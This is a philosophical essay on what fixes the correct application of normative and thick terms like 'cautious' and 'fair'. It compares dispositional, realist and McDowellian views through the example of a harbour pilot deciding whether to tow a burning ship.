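More ordinary examples are equally strong objections to the view. Berg borrows one from Hilary Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches. Someone like Putnam might call both kinds of tree "elms" in broad daylight while wide awake. By Warren's test, this speaker means *elm or beech* by "elm". Yet he knows that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so he would accept correction from a forester. A defender of the view could reply that he is also disposed to defer to foresters, which is surely part of the truth. But Berg objects that what makes the speaker's use correct would then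 lie outside him, and someone would still have to explain what makes the foresters right.

The general difficulty, as Guardo puts it, is why some of a speaker's dispositions should be privileged over others. Her dispositions differ when she is rested and when she is drunk, and a dispositionalist must say why the rested ones determine what she means. It is circular to answer that those are the dispositions with which she gets things right. An appeal to biology looks more promising. Warren suggests that normal situations resemble those in which people's general cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This explains why nerve gas counts as interference and oxygen does not. It is much less clear that evolution can settle which situations are normal for the pilot's judgments about tugs.

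### Why ideal conditions are hard to describe

Defenders of this view can set aside a speaker's mistakes by asking what she would say if nothing could mislead her. Boghossian argues that nobody can describe such conditions without already saying what she means.

His reason is that how people apply a word depends on everything else they believe. Someone who sees a horse in good light may still call it a cow if she has odd beliefs about what cows look like. Removing fog, drink and tiredness will not help her, because her mistake comes from those beliefs. Endlessly many beliefs might mislead someone in this way, so a finite list cannot exclude them all. A general clause that excludes "whatever would mislead her about cows" works only if she means *cow*.

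The pilot's case shows how this happens with a norm. Suppose she falsely believes that fires at this quay burn themselves out. If her principle is to choose the lower chance of grave loss, the belief will mislead her, and ideal conditions ought to remove it. If her principle is "intervene least", that belief makes no difference, but a false belief that the tug's crew have already begun to move the ship would matter a great deal. We have to know which principle she holds before we can say which of her errors matter.

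A dispositionalist who wants to explain all meaning and thought in other terms cannot simply assume that the pilot has every relevant true belief, because saying that she has a true belief about fires already says what her belief is about. Boghossian's objection therefore seems decisive, or close to it, against this most ambitious form of dispositionalism. It has less force against a dispositionalist who takes the pilot's beliefs about ships and chances for granted and wants to explain only what makes an act cautious. That dispositionalist can specify the facts the pilot should know without saying what caution is.

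### What she would do and what she should do

Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition is a fact about what someone will or would do, whereas meaning concerns what she should do. If Jones means addition and wants to keep to what she meant, she should answer "125" to 68 + 57, but it does not follow that she will.

Guardo reports that, on the usual version of the objection, the reason to answer "125" may be weak but does not depend on wanting to give the right answer. A dispositionalist can reject that premise and say only that "+" has correct and incorrect uses.

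Warren admits that people may still make some errors in normal situations, because his definition of those situations may have missed a few sources of interference. Berg argues that this concession leaves the difficulty in place, because the speaker's dispositions in normal situations produce these errors and so can't be what makes them errors. If something else makes them errors, dispositions do not settle what is correct.

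Warren could reply that an occasional slip is an error because it departs from the speaker's usual answers, which is why he asks only for an overwhelming majority. This accounts for slips such as a forgotten carry, but not for Putnam's elms, where the speaker goes wrong every time. A settled prejudice about what is cautious or fair looks much more like the elm case.

### Pettit on how examples exemplify a rule

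Philip Pettit's *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990) gives inclinations a more modest role. He agrees that any finite set of examples *instantiates*, or fits, countless rules, but denies that it *exemplifies* all of them to a given person. Exemplification relates a set of examples, a rule and a person who takes the examples in a certain way.

On this account, the cases a learner sees incline her to carry on in a particular way, and because of that inclination they come to exemplify one rule to her. She can then think of it as *that* rule, in effect pointing to the cases, and try to follow it without having to think about her inclination. The forty decisions instantiate both of the pilot's principles, but if they have left her inclined to choose the safer option, they exemplify only one of them to her.

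Inclinations can mislead, so Pettit ties the rule to the inclination as it operates in favourable conditions. He looks at what people do when their responses conflict, rather than trying to list these conditions. If the pilot judges on Monday that she should tow a burning ship and on Tuesday that she should leave one just like it, she assumes that something went wrong on one of the days. She may remember that she did not sleep on Monday night and discount her Tuesday judgment. When she and a colleague disagree, they likewise look for something that one of them has overlooked. Favourable conditions are those that survive this practice of correction across times and between people.

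This gives the pilot a rule she can get wrong, and it avoids Boghossian's demand for a list of everything that might mislead her. The main criticism is that the practice of correction needs a standard of its own. To discount a response, people must treat whatever produced it as a disturbance. They have done this only finitely often, so the sceptic can ask what makes one way of continuing the practice correct. Pettit may answer that he is describing how people manage to follow rules and doesn't claim to reduce rule-following to something else. That is a fair answer to the sceptic about quus, because people who answer "125" and people who answer "5" would find something to correct.

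It helps less with the fire. Two rested and well-informed pilots may each think the other's judgement is distorted, one by a career on tugs and the other by a career in harbour offices. Unless they agree on which career is the disturbance, they cannot use the practice to discount either response. Pettit accepts that rule-following is precarious in this way. If people cannot resolve a conflict however hard they try, they may have to conclude that they were not following a common rule.

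### Values and ideal judges

Philosophers have also defended this kind of theory in ethics, where they usually take beliefs and desires for granted and so avoid the most serious part of Boghossian's objection. *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), contains two influential versions.

David Lewis holds that something of the appropriate kind is a value exactly when people like us would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. To value something, in his view, is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when someone has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means vividly grasping what it would be like and not just knowing facts about it. Lewis allows that people might turn out to be disposed to value different things, in which case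 who counts as "us", and so what counts as a value, would depend on who is speaking.

Michael Smith reaches a similar theory from a puzzle about motivation. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem necessarily connected with having a reason that moves one to act. Such reasons consist partly of desires, and it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire. Smith proposes that judging an act right is believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is irrational by her own standards, so the belief is connected with motivation without being a desire.

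In his later work Smith treats the fully rational self as an adviser, not a model to copy. He considers a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If she were fully rational, she would walk across the court and shake her opponent's hand. But she is so angry that if she tried, she would hit him with her racket. Her fully rational self, knowing this, would want her to leave the court. Smith also thinks that fully rational people would converge in what they wanted. If they would not, there are no facts about what is right of the kind people assert in moral judgements.

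These are theories of what is valuable or right, so they bear most directly on whether the pilot *ought* to tow. On a parallel account of caution, an act would be cautious if she would judge it cautious under ideal conditions. Both accounts need someone to say what the ideal conditions are.

### Two ways to idealise the pilot

Suppose we idealise the pilot by giving her more information. She learns the state of every bulkhead, the wind for the next six hours and the outcome of every comparable fire. The figures of 2% and 15% don't change, but she now sees that in a thousand such fires, towing would lead to about 20 grave losses and leaving the ship would lead to about 150. She might well decide that towing was plainly the cautious choice.

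Suppose we idealise her by adding experience, as Lewis's emphasis on imagination might suggest. Her forty decisions included no intervention that failed, so she doesn't know what one is like. We have her live through several. A towline breaks, the burning ship drifts onto the ferry berth, and people die because of an order she gave. She still accepts that this happens in only 2% of cases. But she may become convinced that a cautious person does not start something she cannot stop, and judge that the ship should stay where it is.

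Neither process has made her drunk, tired or misinformed, and each has given her something she lacked. Yet one idealised pilot would call towing cautious and the other would not, so as advisers they would give her opposite advice.

Someone might object that the experienced pilot has seen an unfair sample. If she lives through the 20 losses from towing, she should also live through the 150 from leaving ships at the quay. This is a good correction and might change her mind, but it depends on counting a loss she caused and a loss she allowed equally in her idea of caution, which someone who favours "intervene least" may well reject. The order could matter too. She might see the losses at the quay as bad luck if she had lived through the failed tows first, but see a failed tow as an acceptable loss under a sound policy if she had begun at the quay.

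### What could make one idealisation the right one

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines this choice in theories of value. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her would value it, and asks what makes a particular way of idealising her authoritative. He concludes that neither the world nor the person's attitudes seem able to make it so.

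Full information is the most natural candidate that doesn't refer to her attitudes. It plainly improves her judgement when she is wrong about how to get something she already wants, like someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin. But the pilot is torn between two ideas of caution, and she could know everything about ships and still be torn. Carlsmith also doubts that a being who knew everything would have much authority over anyone. Its mind would be so unlike hers that she might not recognise its concerns, and different routes to full knowledge might produce beings who disagreed.

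The pilot's current attitudes may not settle which version of her counts. If she trusts statistics more than vivid memories, perhaps the informed version counts. But she may be as divided about this as she is about the ship. Even if she isn't, it is unclear why her opinion about how to form judgements should overrule her opinion about burning ships. People sometimes give up a method of reflection because they reject its conclusions. If her preferred method led her to conclude that she should let a crew drown, she might reasonably decide that something was wrong with the method.

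That suggests asking which method she would prefer if she were idealised. But this is circular, and Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. Looking for a method she would endorse after being idealised by it doesn't help either, because too many methods pass that test. The informed pilot would recommend more information, for example, and the experienced pilot would recommend more experience.

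None of this matters if all reasonable idealisations agree, and in many cases they probably would. It is hard to imagine an improved version of the pilot who would call it cautious to tow the ship through a crowded ferry lane at full speed to save ten minutes. Carlsmith allows that this limited agreement may be enough for much of practical life. Where the idealisations disagree, he thinks people have to choose for themselves which possible advisers to trust, and that in doing so they partly create their values.

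This seems the right conclusion about the fire, if the two idealised pilots really would disagree. But it means giving up, for that case, what made dispositions attractive, which was that they were supposed to contain an answer before the ship caught fire. If the pilot has to decide which idealised version of herself to follow, her dispositions have given her two answers, and her decision settles between them.

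### When the sentence about towing is true

On this view, "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" is true if and only if the pilot would judge towing to be cautious in conditions C. In a community version of the view, the relevant judgment is that of competent pilots instead of hers. Because both versions depend on what people would judge, the sentence can be true even if nobody has yet thought about burning ships.

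The view also allows the pilot to be wrong, because what she thinks on the night may differ from what she would think in conditions C. But if she and her colleague would still differ in C, and the truth of what each says depends on the speaker's own dispositions, then she can truly say that towing is cautious while he truly denies it. It is then hard to see what they disagree about.

The sentence about the fire may be true if C is information but false if C is experience. A dispositionalist who has no reason to prefer either could count the sentence as true only if every acceptable idealisation would support it, and as false only if every one would oppose it. If the two idealisations disagree, the sentence is then neither true nor false.

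The woman who objects to her neighbours' wages has a stronger case on this view than on the sceptic's. Her neighbours all call the wages fair, but they might not if they knew how the women lived. If they would then stop calling them fair, that is enough on this view to make her right. If they would still call the wages fair in any conditions a dispositionalist could describe as ideal, she is wrong. Anyone who thinks she would still be right has to appeal to something other than dispositions.

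## The view that properties in the world settle it

If "unfair" refers to a property that wages can have regardless of what people think, the woman who objects to her neighbours' wages could be right even if everyone would disagree with her on reflection. On this view, people's use of a word connects it to a property, and the property determines what else the word correctly applies to, including things nobody has encountered. Its defenders usually start with words for substances, where the view is most convincing.

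### How "water" outruns its users

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it is H2O. They recognised it by its look, its taste and where they found it. Hilary Putnam argued that such features do not settle what the word applies to. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear, odourless liquid in the rivers has a different chemical structure, abbreviated as XYZ. A visitor from Earth who called this liquid water would be mistaken, even if it fitted every description she associated with the word.

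Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, explains that speakers attach a word like "water" to some samples, assuming these are all of one kind, and the word then applies to anything else of that kind. Speakers need not know what makes the samples alike. A sailor in 1700 who used "water" for some other clear liquid was wrong, because the liquid was of a different kind from the samples. That was already true in 1700, although no chemist could have told him.

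But samples of water are alike in many ways. Sayre-McCord points out that everything that has influenced people's use of "water" might turn out to have been liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. We would not conclude that "water" means whatever is liquid at that temperature, because we let natural science decide which similarity counts. No science has the authority to decide this for caution, so anyone who wants to treat "cautious" like "water" needs something else to select the property.

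### Naturalness

One candidate is a theory that philosophers often attribute to David Lewis. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, calls it the folklore version of Lewis, because it extends to thought what Lewis proposed for public language. On this theory, a word means whatever the best overall interpretation of the speaker's words assigns to it. An interpretation is better the more of the speaker's firmly held beliefs it makes true, and the more *natural* the properties it assigns to the words. The most natural properties are the basic ones, such as those that a finished physics would mention, and others are less natural the further they are from these.

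Natural properties therefore attract reference, whether or not speakers have ever thought about naturalness. This helps answer Kripke's sceptic, who could reinterpret any thought the pilot used to try to exclude strange readings of her principle, since naturalness isn't one of her thoughts. On this theory, naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means one thing and not another, whereas simplicity, in the reply that Kripke rejected, was only evidence about what she means.

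The theory deals well with contrived rivals. The principle that reverses itself after the pilot's fortieth decision fits her record perfectly, but it is less natural because it joins two opposite properties at an arbitrary point. The theory also allows for mistakes. If the pilot had once misread a tide table and chosen badly, "choose the lower chance of grave loss" would fit only 39 of her 40 decisions, whereas a principle with a special clause for that night would fit all 40. But the loss of naturalness from adding the clause would outweigh the improvement in fit, so the simpler principle would still be hers, and her choice that night would have violated it.

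Kripke's sceptic also wanted something that could justify the pilot's answer, and the theory does less well at providing that. The pilot may not know which properties are natural. If she doesn't, she can't cite naturalness as her reason for towing the ship.

Naturalness also does little to decide between her two remaining principles, which fit the record equally well. If we measure naturalness by how long a definition in terms of physics would have to be, both properties are far from basic. A definition of "grave loss" would have to mention lives, livelihoods and what matters to people, and a definition of "intervention" would have to say what counts as an action and what would have happened without it. The first principle gains no advantage from being about chances. Even if chances belong to physics, the chance of a *grave loss* does not, and the sciences have as much use for the idea of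 an intervention as for that of a risk. Nobody can measure the lengths of these definitions precisely enough to say which property is more natural, and it would be odd if the pilot's duty of caution on the night of the fire depended on the answer.

### Causal regulation

Richard Boyd, who defends the view that there are moral facts, explains reference in terms of causes. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) quotes his account. Roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include reliable ways of recognising easy cases, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they are in place, the kind *regulates* the use of the term.

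Boyd thinks moral words work like this too. His theory appealed to philosophers who wanted moral facts to be part of the natural world but had no answer to G. E. Moore's argument that "good" cannot be defined. Moore argued that whatever definition someone offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. On Boyd's theory, goodness could still be a natural property, just as water was H2O even when people could sensibly ask whether it was. David Brink, whose view Horgan and Timmons combine with Boyd's, suggests what kind of property moral words might pick out. He thinks people, actions and policies are good insofar as they contribute to human needs, wants and capacities.

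Causes can distinguish two principles that fit the pilot's record equally well. Lower risk and less intervention always went together in that record, but only one of them may have guided her decisions. In a kitchen where every fire gives off both smoke and heat, an alarm may still respond only to the smoke, and anyone who opens it can find out. If the pilot consulted accident tables before each decision and never considered how much work an option would take, she was guided by the chance of loss. If she had learnt from her first captain to leave ships alone when in doubt, she was guided by the amount of intervention.

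But the pilot may have attended to both properties, or to neither and gone by how anxious an option made her feel. To find out which property guided her choice, we would have to ask what she would have done if the two had not occurred together, for instance if keeping the tanker at anchor had been more dangerous than moving it. That is a question about her dispositions, and it brings back the problem of which conditions count.

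Boyd's mechanisms also work over longer periods and through more people than one pilot. In a harbour where pilots call dangerous habits cautious, ships sink, and the survivors may change what they teach. Because losses drive this change, it favours "choose the lower chance of grave loss". But if boards of inquiry are quicker to blame a pilot for what she did than for what she left alone, their verdicts favour "intervene least". In Horgan and Timmons's statement of Boyd's thesis, exactly one natural property must regulate a moral term. If both pressures are strong, no single property regulates "cautious" in that harbour, so Boyd's theory does not give the word one referent.

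### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the best-known objection to Boyd's theory in the early 1990s. They imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours, where people use "good" and "right" as we do, to recommend actions, praise and blame one another, and decide what to do. For the sake of argument, Horgan and Timmons accept Boyd's claim that some property regulates each moral word on each planet. On Earth, the property that regulates "right" is the one described by a consequentialist theory, on which whether an act is right depends on its results. On Moral Twin Earth, it is the one described by a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results.

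Suppose an Earthling and a Twin Earthling consider whether to kill one innocent person to save five. The Earthling says that the killing is right, and the Twin Earthling says that it is not. If "right" refers to whatever regulates its use, the Earthling has said that the killing has the consequentialist property, and the Twin Earthling has said that it lacks the deontological one. Both statements could be true. The speakers would not contradict each other, just as an Earthling who said "That isn't water" about a glass of XYZ would not contradict a Twin Earthling who said "That is water".

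For water, this is the right result. Once the two speakers have learnt some chemistry, they can agree to use different words and have nothing left to argue about. But the speakers who discuss the killing seem to disagree, and would continue to do so even after learning what regulates their words. Horgan and Timmons think that if the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer to whatever natural properties regulate their use. They treat such intuitions as evidence about meaning, much as linguists treat people's sense of which sentences are grammatical. They think this evidence is often powerful but can mislead.

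They also cite Putnam's account of a real disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible, even if poor children would grow up illiterate without it. Putnam thought that Nozick's premises were unsupported, and Nozick thought that Putnam was in the grip of paternalism. Both had considered the matter carefully, and it is hard to believe that more reflection would have made them agree. If different properties regulated what each of them called wrong, Boyd's theory would imply that they weren't disagreeing.

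Horgan and Timmons argue that we can't identify the property as whatever fits the platitudes everyone accepts about right and wrong, because those platitudes contain too little to single out one property. One of their examples is that if an action is wrong, all things considered, then one ought not to do it. Platitudes about caution have the same problem. Both sides in the harbour accept that cautious people avoid needless danger and do not act rashly, but they still disagree about the ship.

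*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) poses the problem for a single person. In its example, you wake in hospital after a spaceship crash, convinced that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save several others. Investigators find that you come from a planet where total happiness causally regulates moral concepts, so the nurse supposes that the crash has impaired your moral judgement. You may still wonder whether facts about causal regulation establish that pushing him is right.

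The pilot could be in a similar position. If a historian proved that "intervene least" had regulated the word "cautious" in the pilot's harbour for two centuries, the pilot might accept that she had been using the word wrongly, but the proof would hardly persuade her to let the ship burn if she thought a 15% chance of disaster was too high.

### Regulation by moral kinds

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it places an epistemic constraint on reference. For Boyd, a property must causally influence how people use a word, and what they say with the word must also tend to become approximately true of the property. So Horgan and Timmons can't just stipulate that a property causes each community's judgements. They also have to show that the communities are learning about different properties, and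 that neither is mistaken about a property they share.

Sayre-McCord accepts that the objection works against the claim that moral words refer to *natural* kinds. He thinks they refer to *moral* kinds, the kinds that the best moral theory would recognise. A moral kind can include acts that have little in common from a scientist's point of view. If one community uses "good" in response to pleasure and another in response to the satisfaction of preferences, they mean the same by it as long as both are responding to things that are in fact good. Utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls judge institutions by different criteria, but on his view they can all be talking about justice because their criteria developed in response to instances of it.

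Sayre-McCord also describes a community that calls something "just" only if it conforms to the existing social rules, where neither the rules nor anything that conforms to them is even approximately just. He thinks their word would not mean justice, even if it guided their actions as ours does. The neighbours who pay women half as much are different because they learnt "fair" partly from sharing food and taking turns, which are often fair. On his account, they can therefore mean fairness by the word and be wrong about wages.

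On his account, the question about the fire is which of the two properties matters morally. If caution is worth having because it protects people from grave losses, then the amount of intervention merely accompanied caution in the pilot's 40 decisions, like the temperature of the samples of water. But on some moral theories, causing a harm is worse than allowing one, and if the best theory is one of these, "intervene least" might come closer to what caution is. The pilot and her colleague can disagree about this while meaning the same thing by "cautious", which is an advantage over Boyd's theory as Horgan and Timmons state it. However, neither can settle the argument by appealing to the meaning of "cautious", because what the word refers to depends on which of them is right.

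### Reference fixed by practical role

If people on both planets use "right" to guide what they do, perhaps that use gives the word its reference. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) explain this kind of stability in terms of naturalness. They propose that a property is perfectly natural if it is basic in any serious science, and they count moral theory as one. Suppose that Immanuel Kant was right and an act is permissible only if it passes the test of his categorical imperative, which roughly asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. A community of utilitarians, who use "permissible" for whatever produces the most pleasure, would still refer to the Kantian property, because its much greater naturalness outweighs their many false statements about it.

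Williams objects that other disciplines have basic properties too. In a community of egoists, people might call an act right whenever it maximises the agent's self-interest, a property that could be basic in economics or in the theory of prudence. That property would then be as natural as moral rightness and would fit what the egoists say much better. The theory therefore implies that they would be referring to self-interest, even though they used the word exactly as others use "right" in deciding and blaming. Williams thinks any version of the theory will face this problem, because a community could always mistake some natural property for rightness.

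His own proposal is that the correct interpretation of someone's thoughts is the one on which she responds best to her reasons, given her experiences and her dispositions to act. If someone has seen 500 green emeralds, and her evidence gives her reason to expect more green ones rather than "grue" ones, this account favours interpreting her as expecting green ones.

To apply this to moral concepts, he imagines that Sally has a concept W. She blames people for acts she judges to be W, unless she thinks they have an excuse, and doesn't blame them for acts she judges not to be W. She judges that Harry's cheating in his exams was W and that his tactical voting was not. Her pattern of blame makes sense if W means *morally wrong*. It doesn't make sense if W means *failing to produce the most pleasure* because, assuming that this isn't what wrongness is, such a failure alone is no reason to blame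 anyone. It also doesn't make sense if W means *deceptive in pursuit of self-interest*, because an act could be wrong in some other way, so judging that it was not deceptive would be no reason to withhold blame. Sally's W therefore refers to wrongness, even if she is a utilitarian with a mistaken theory of what wrongness is.

Williams's argument relies on two controversial assumptions. One is that making sense of Sally's blame takes priority over making sense of the rest of what she thinks. The other is that everyone, whatever their aims, has the same reasons to blame people for wrong acts. If Boyd is right that moral reasons depend on people's aims, Williams can still show that the word has a stable reference, but only among people who share the relevant aim.

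Others have tried to derive a concept's reference solely from its role in reasoning. *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair 2017) examines one such theory, by Ralph Wedgwood. According to Wedgwood, a rule of practical reasoning defines the thought that one option is a better thing to do than another. Under this rule, someone who accepts the thought is committed to intending the first option over the second, if she does either. He then argues that the thought must refer to the relation that makes this intention correct, namely being a better thing to do.

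Sinclair replies that a rule connecting thoughts with intentions operates entirely inside someone's head. A person could follow it perfectly without being sensitive to any property in the world, so it is hard to see how her thought could refer to one. Wedgwood can say that there are independent reasons to think moral concepts refer to properties, and that the rule only determines which. But Sinclair objects that two people could then follow the same rule while only one of them referred to anything. He concludes that the role of moral concepts supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express motivating attitudes and do not describe moral properties. On this view, the speakers from the two planets disagree because their attitudes conflict.

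Williams can draw on more than Sally's role, because he also uses the facts about what there is reason to blame people for. Someone who accepts those facts can use them to connect Sally's concept to the world. Sinclair's non-cognitivist would presumably deny that they are facts of the robust kind the argument needs. The dispute therefore depends on whether such facts exist, which no theory of reference can settle by itself.

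### How "cautious" differs from "ought"

Moral Twin Earth is most persuasive for words such as "right" and "ought", which describe little about an act. "Cautious" describes an act as well as evaluating it. If people in another port used a word to recommend running through crowded ferry lanes at full speed, we would not translate it as "cautious", no matter how much it guided their decisions. "Bold" would be a better guess. But if they used a word to say that pilots ought to do this, we would translate it as "ought" and tell them they were wrong.

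Suppose that the chance of loss regulates "cautious" in one port and the amount of intervention regulates it in another. When pilots from the two ports argue about the burning ship, it isn't absurd to say that they mean slightly different things by the word and that each has said something true. They could agree to use two words and still disagree about whether to tow the ship. So the intuition that Horgan and Timmons rely on seems to apply mainly to the dispute about what to do. If so, causal regulation is more plausible for "cautious" than for "ought", although "cautious" may then refer to something different in each port.

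For the same reason, the role of "cautious" in decisions does less to fix its reference. The pilot can think that towing is cautious and still sensibly refuse. But if she generally treats caution as a reason for an option when lives are at stake, Williams's method somewhat favours the first principle, because a lower chance of people dying is plainly such a reason. Least intervention is such a reason only if causing a loss is worse than allowing it. If the chances are 2% and 15% and the losses are the same size, she would have to count a loss she caused as more than seven and a half times as bad as one she allowed for this difference to favour leaving the ship. Few people would go that far, though some think that numbers should not be weighed against each other in this way at all.

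### When the sentence is true

On this view, "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" is true if and only if towing has the property that "cautious" refers to. If that property is having the lower chance of grave loss, the sentence is true, because 2% is less than 15%. If it is requiring the least intervention, the sentence is false. Either way, its truth doesn't depend on what anyone would judge, so every pilot in the harbour could be wrong about it, and the answer was fixed before anyone had thought about burning ships. If neither naturalness nor causes nor the role of the word selects one property over the other, the sentence has no definite truth-value on this view, even though towing definitely has the first property and lacks the second.

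## The view that correctness can be seen only from within a practice

John McDowell thinks it was a mistake to look for something outside caution to settle what is cautious. On his view, towing the burning ship may well be cautious, and if it is, someone with the right upbringing can see that. But nobody can say what makes it cautious in terms that would satisfy a person with no feeling for caution.

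### Rails and vertigo

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that both parts of the picture people tend to have of understanding a rule are illusions. The first part is that when someone has understood the order "+2", a mechanism in her mind reliably produces the right numbers. The second is that the numbers are already there, like rails that her mind follows once she understands the rule, and that the rails would run where they do whatever people happened to find natural.

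He begins with the mechanism we imagine guiding a pupil. Nothing a pupil has said or done, including saying "I'm adding 2 each time", rules out his writing 1004 after 1000, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. If he wrote 1004 and would not admit to a slip, the mechanism we had imagined could not have been guiding him before either. He can't rule this out by saying that he knows in his own case that he won't go astray, because the pupil who writes 1004 could have said the same.

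Up to this point McDowell sounds like Kripke's sceptic, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks we are right to be confident that an ordinary pupil will write 1002, and wants only to change our idea of what that confidence rests on. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who says that people learn words in some contexts and expect one another to use them in new ones. Nothing guarantees that they will do this in the same way, but on the whole they do, because they share what Cavell calls "the whirl of organism", which includes interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of which things are similar.

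McDowell says people can feel a kind of vertigo at the thought that arithmetic rests on nothing firmer than our shared practices. To escape it, they adopt what he calls a "consoling myth", in which rules are like rails that fix every correct step in advance. He proposes that we stop trying to judge our practices from a standpoint outside all of them, since no one can occupy it. Within the practice of adding, 125 is simply the right answer to 68 + 57.

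McDowell also rejects the view that a community's agreement or inclinations determine what is correct in a new case. He wants to show that Wittgenstein didn't hold this view either, as Marie McGinn explains in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*. In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), McDowell relies on Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. The sceptic's regress of rules for reading rules begins only if understanding always means choosing one reading among several. A trained pilot usually understands "be cautious" without choosing a reading, as a speaker of English understands "shut the door".

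On this account, training and agreement enable people to see which application is correct, but they do not make it correct. So the woman who objects to her neighbours' wages can be right even if they all disagree with her and would go on disagreeing, because she notices an unfairness that they miss.

*Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* describes the objection that McDowell's reading reinstates a form of platonism, the view that the correct steps exist independently of us. If no one's inclinations determine the correct step, it is hard to see how that step differs from a rail. McDowell can answer that someone could trace rails without sharing any of our responses, but only people who have those responses can see the correct step. Colour is a partial parallel. An investigator with very different senses might not see colours and still be under no illusion, yet a person who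 calls a ripe tomato green is wrong. The parallel helps less with the fire, because people with normal sight agree about tomatoes.

### Why a rulebook cannot capture caution

McDowell is mainly interested in virtue, which he thinks of as a kind of knowledge. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and noticing it is her reason for acting. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that what she knows cannot be stated as a set of principles from which her judgements follow. The best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtly someone wrote down her moral outlook as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. Philosophers call this claim the *uncodifiability* of virtue.

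If this view is true of caution, it may be a mistake to ask which principle the pilot had been following. "Choose the lower chance of grave loss" and "intervene least" both summarise what she learnt, and both could fail in other cases. If she followed the first, she would send a tug crew into the smoke to reduce the chance of grave loss from 2% to 1.9%. If she followed the second, she would watch a loose barge drift towards a bathing beach. She might reject both actions and still understand caution very well.

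She sees which fact matters without using a formula. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. He could have acted on either fact, but he saw the friend's trouble as the important one. McDowell adds that for a virtuous person the party is *silenced* rather than outweighed, so that here and now it gives no reason to leave the friend. In the case of the fire, a 2% chance of disaster can still count against towing while she decides, because McDowell allows that the gravity of a risk, compared with the importance of facing it, helps to determine what virtue requires. The risk is silenced only once she has seen what to do.

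McDowell also has an account of how people learn this. A teacher shows the pupil what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why, and the pupil then copes with new ones. McDowell thinks we should accept as a fact that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, a few examples can sharpen someone's sense of which situations are alike. The pupil's success can seem so remarkable that we suppose the pupil has worked out a hidden formula, but the pupil would have had to divine it from very sparse teaching, and the teacher can't state it either. McDowell's account removes this bad explanation but leaves most of the explaining to psychology.

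### Splitting "courageous" in two

Philosophers call words such as "courageous", "cruel" and "cautious" *thick*, because they seem both to describe an act and to evaluate it. Many non-cognitivists divide such a concept into a description, which determines what the word applies to, and an attitude towards whatever fits the description. In an example invented by Allan Gibbard, the Kumi call an act "gopa" if it is the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. A visitor who was appalled by the killing could still learn to use the word perfectly.

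McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) argues that thick concepts, such as courage, do not generally consist of a description and an attitude. Croom (2010) sets out and defends this argument in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If "courageous" did consist of these two parts, an outsider could learn the description without understanding why people admire courage, and could then predict which new acts they would call courageous. But the acts may have no *descriptive pattern*, meaning no similarity that anyone can state without evaluative words. In that case the term is *shapeless* at the level of description, and the outsider will fail as soon as the new cases differ enough from the old ones. Only somebody who understands the point of admiring courage can see what the cases have in common.

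Shapelessness is a claim about everything a term applies to, so the pilot's record doesn't refute it. Her 40 decisions do share a descriptive pattern, since in each she chose the option that required least intervention. But people also speak of a cautious investor, a cautious translator and a cautious parent, and it is far from obvious what their actions share apart from being cautious. Even "the lower chance of grave loss" is not a purely descriptive phrase, because deciding which losses are grave requires a judgement about what matters.

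Croom tries defining courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital to quieten them so that he can read might fit that definition, but he isn't courageous. Requiring the determination to be appropriate doesn't help, because deciding what is appropriate takes the evaluative outlook that the description was meant to do without. This shows that one short description fails, but not that every longer one would. Some philosophers argue that there must be a pattern, or nobody could have learnt the word from a finite number of examples.

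McDowell discusses rails to weaken the assumption that such a pattern must exist. He thinks people expect a description to lie behind "courageous" because they believe that going on in the same way requires a track that an outsider could follow. If even "+2" has no such track, the lack of one for another word is no sign that its users are merely venting their feelings. This removes one reason for expecting a pattern but does not prove that there is none.

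### Blackburn's reply

Simon Blackburn doubts that most of these words carry any particular attitude. Someone can be too industrious, and entirely misdirected industry is still industry. He thinks we could stop disapproving of greed without changing what "greedy" means. A speaker discussing whether Luciano Pavarotti was fat may convey distaste by tone of voice, but the only two things to discuss are his size and how to feel about it. "Cautious" seems to fit this account well. A shipowner who sighs that the pilot is "being cautious again" means the same by "cautious" as the instructor who praises her for it.

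Blackburn also warns that fusing description and attitude would make disagreement impossible. If my concept of lewdness includes my reaction to it, then a person who reacts differently has a different concept, and we are talking about different things.

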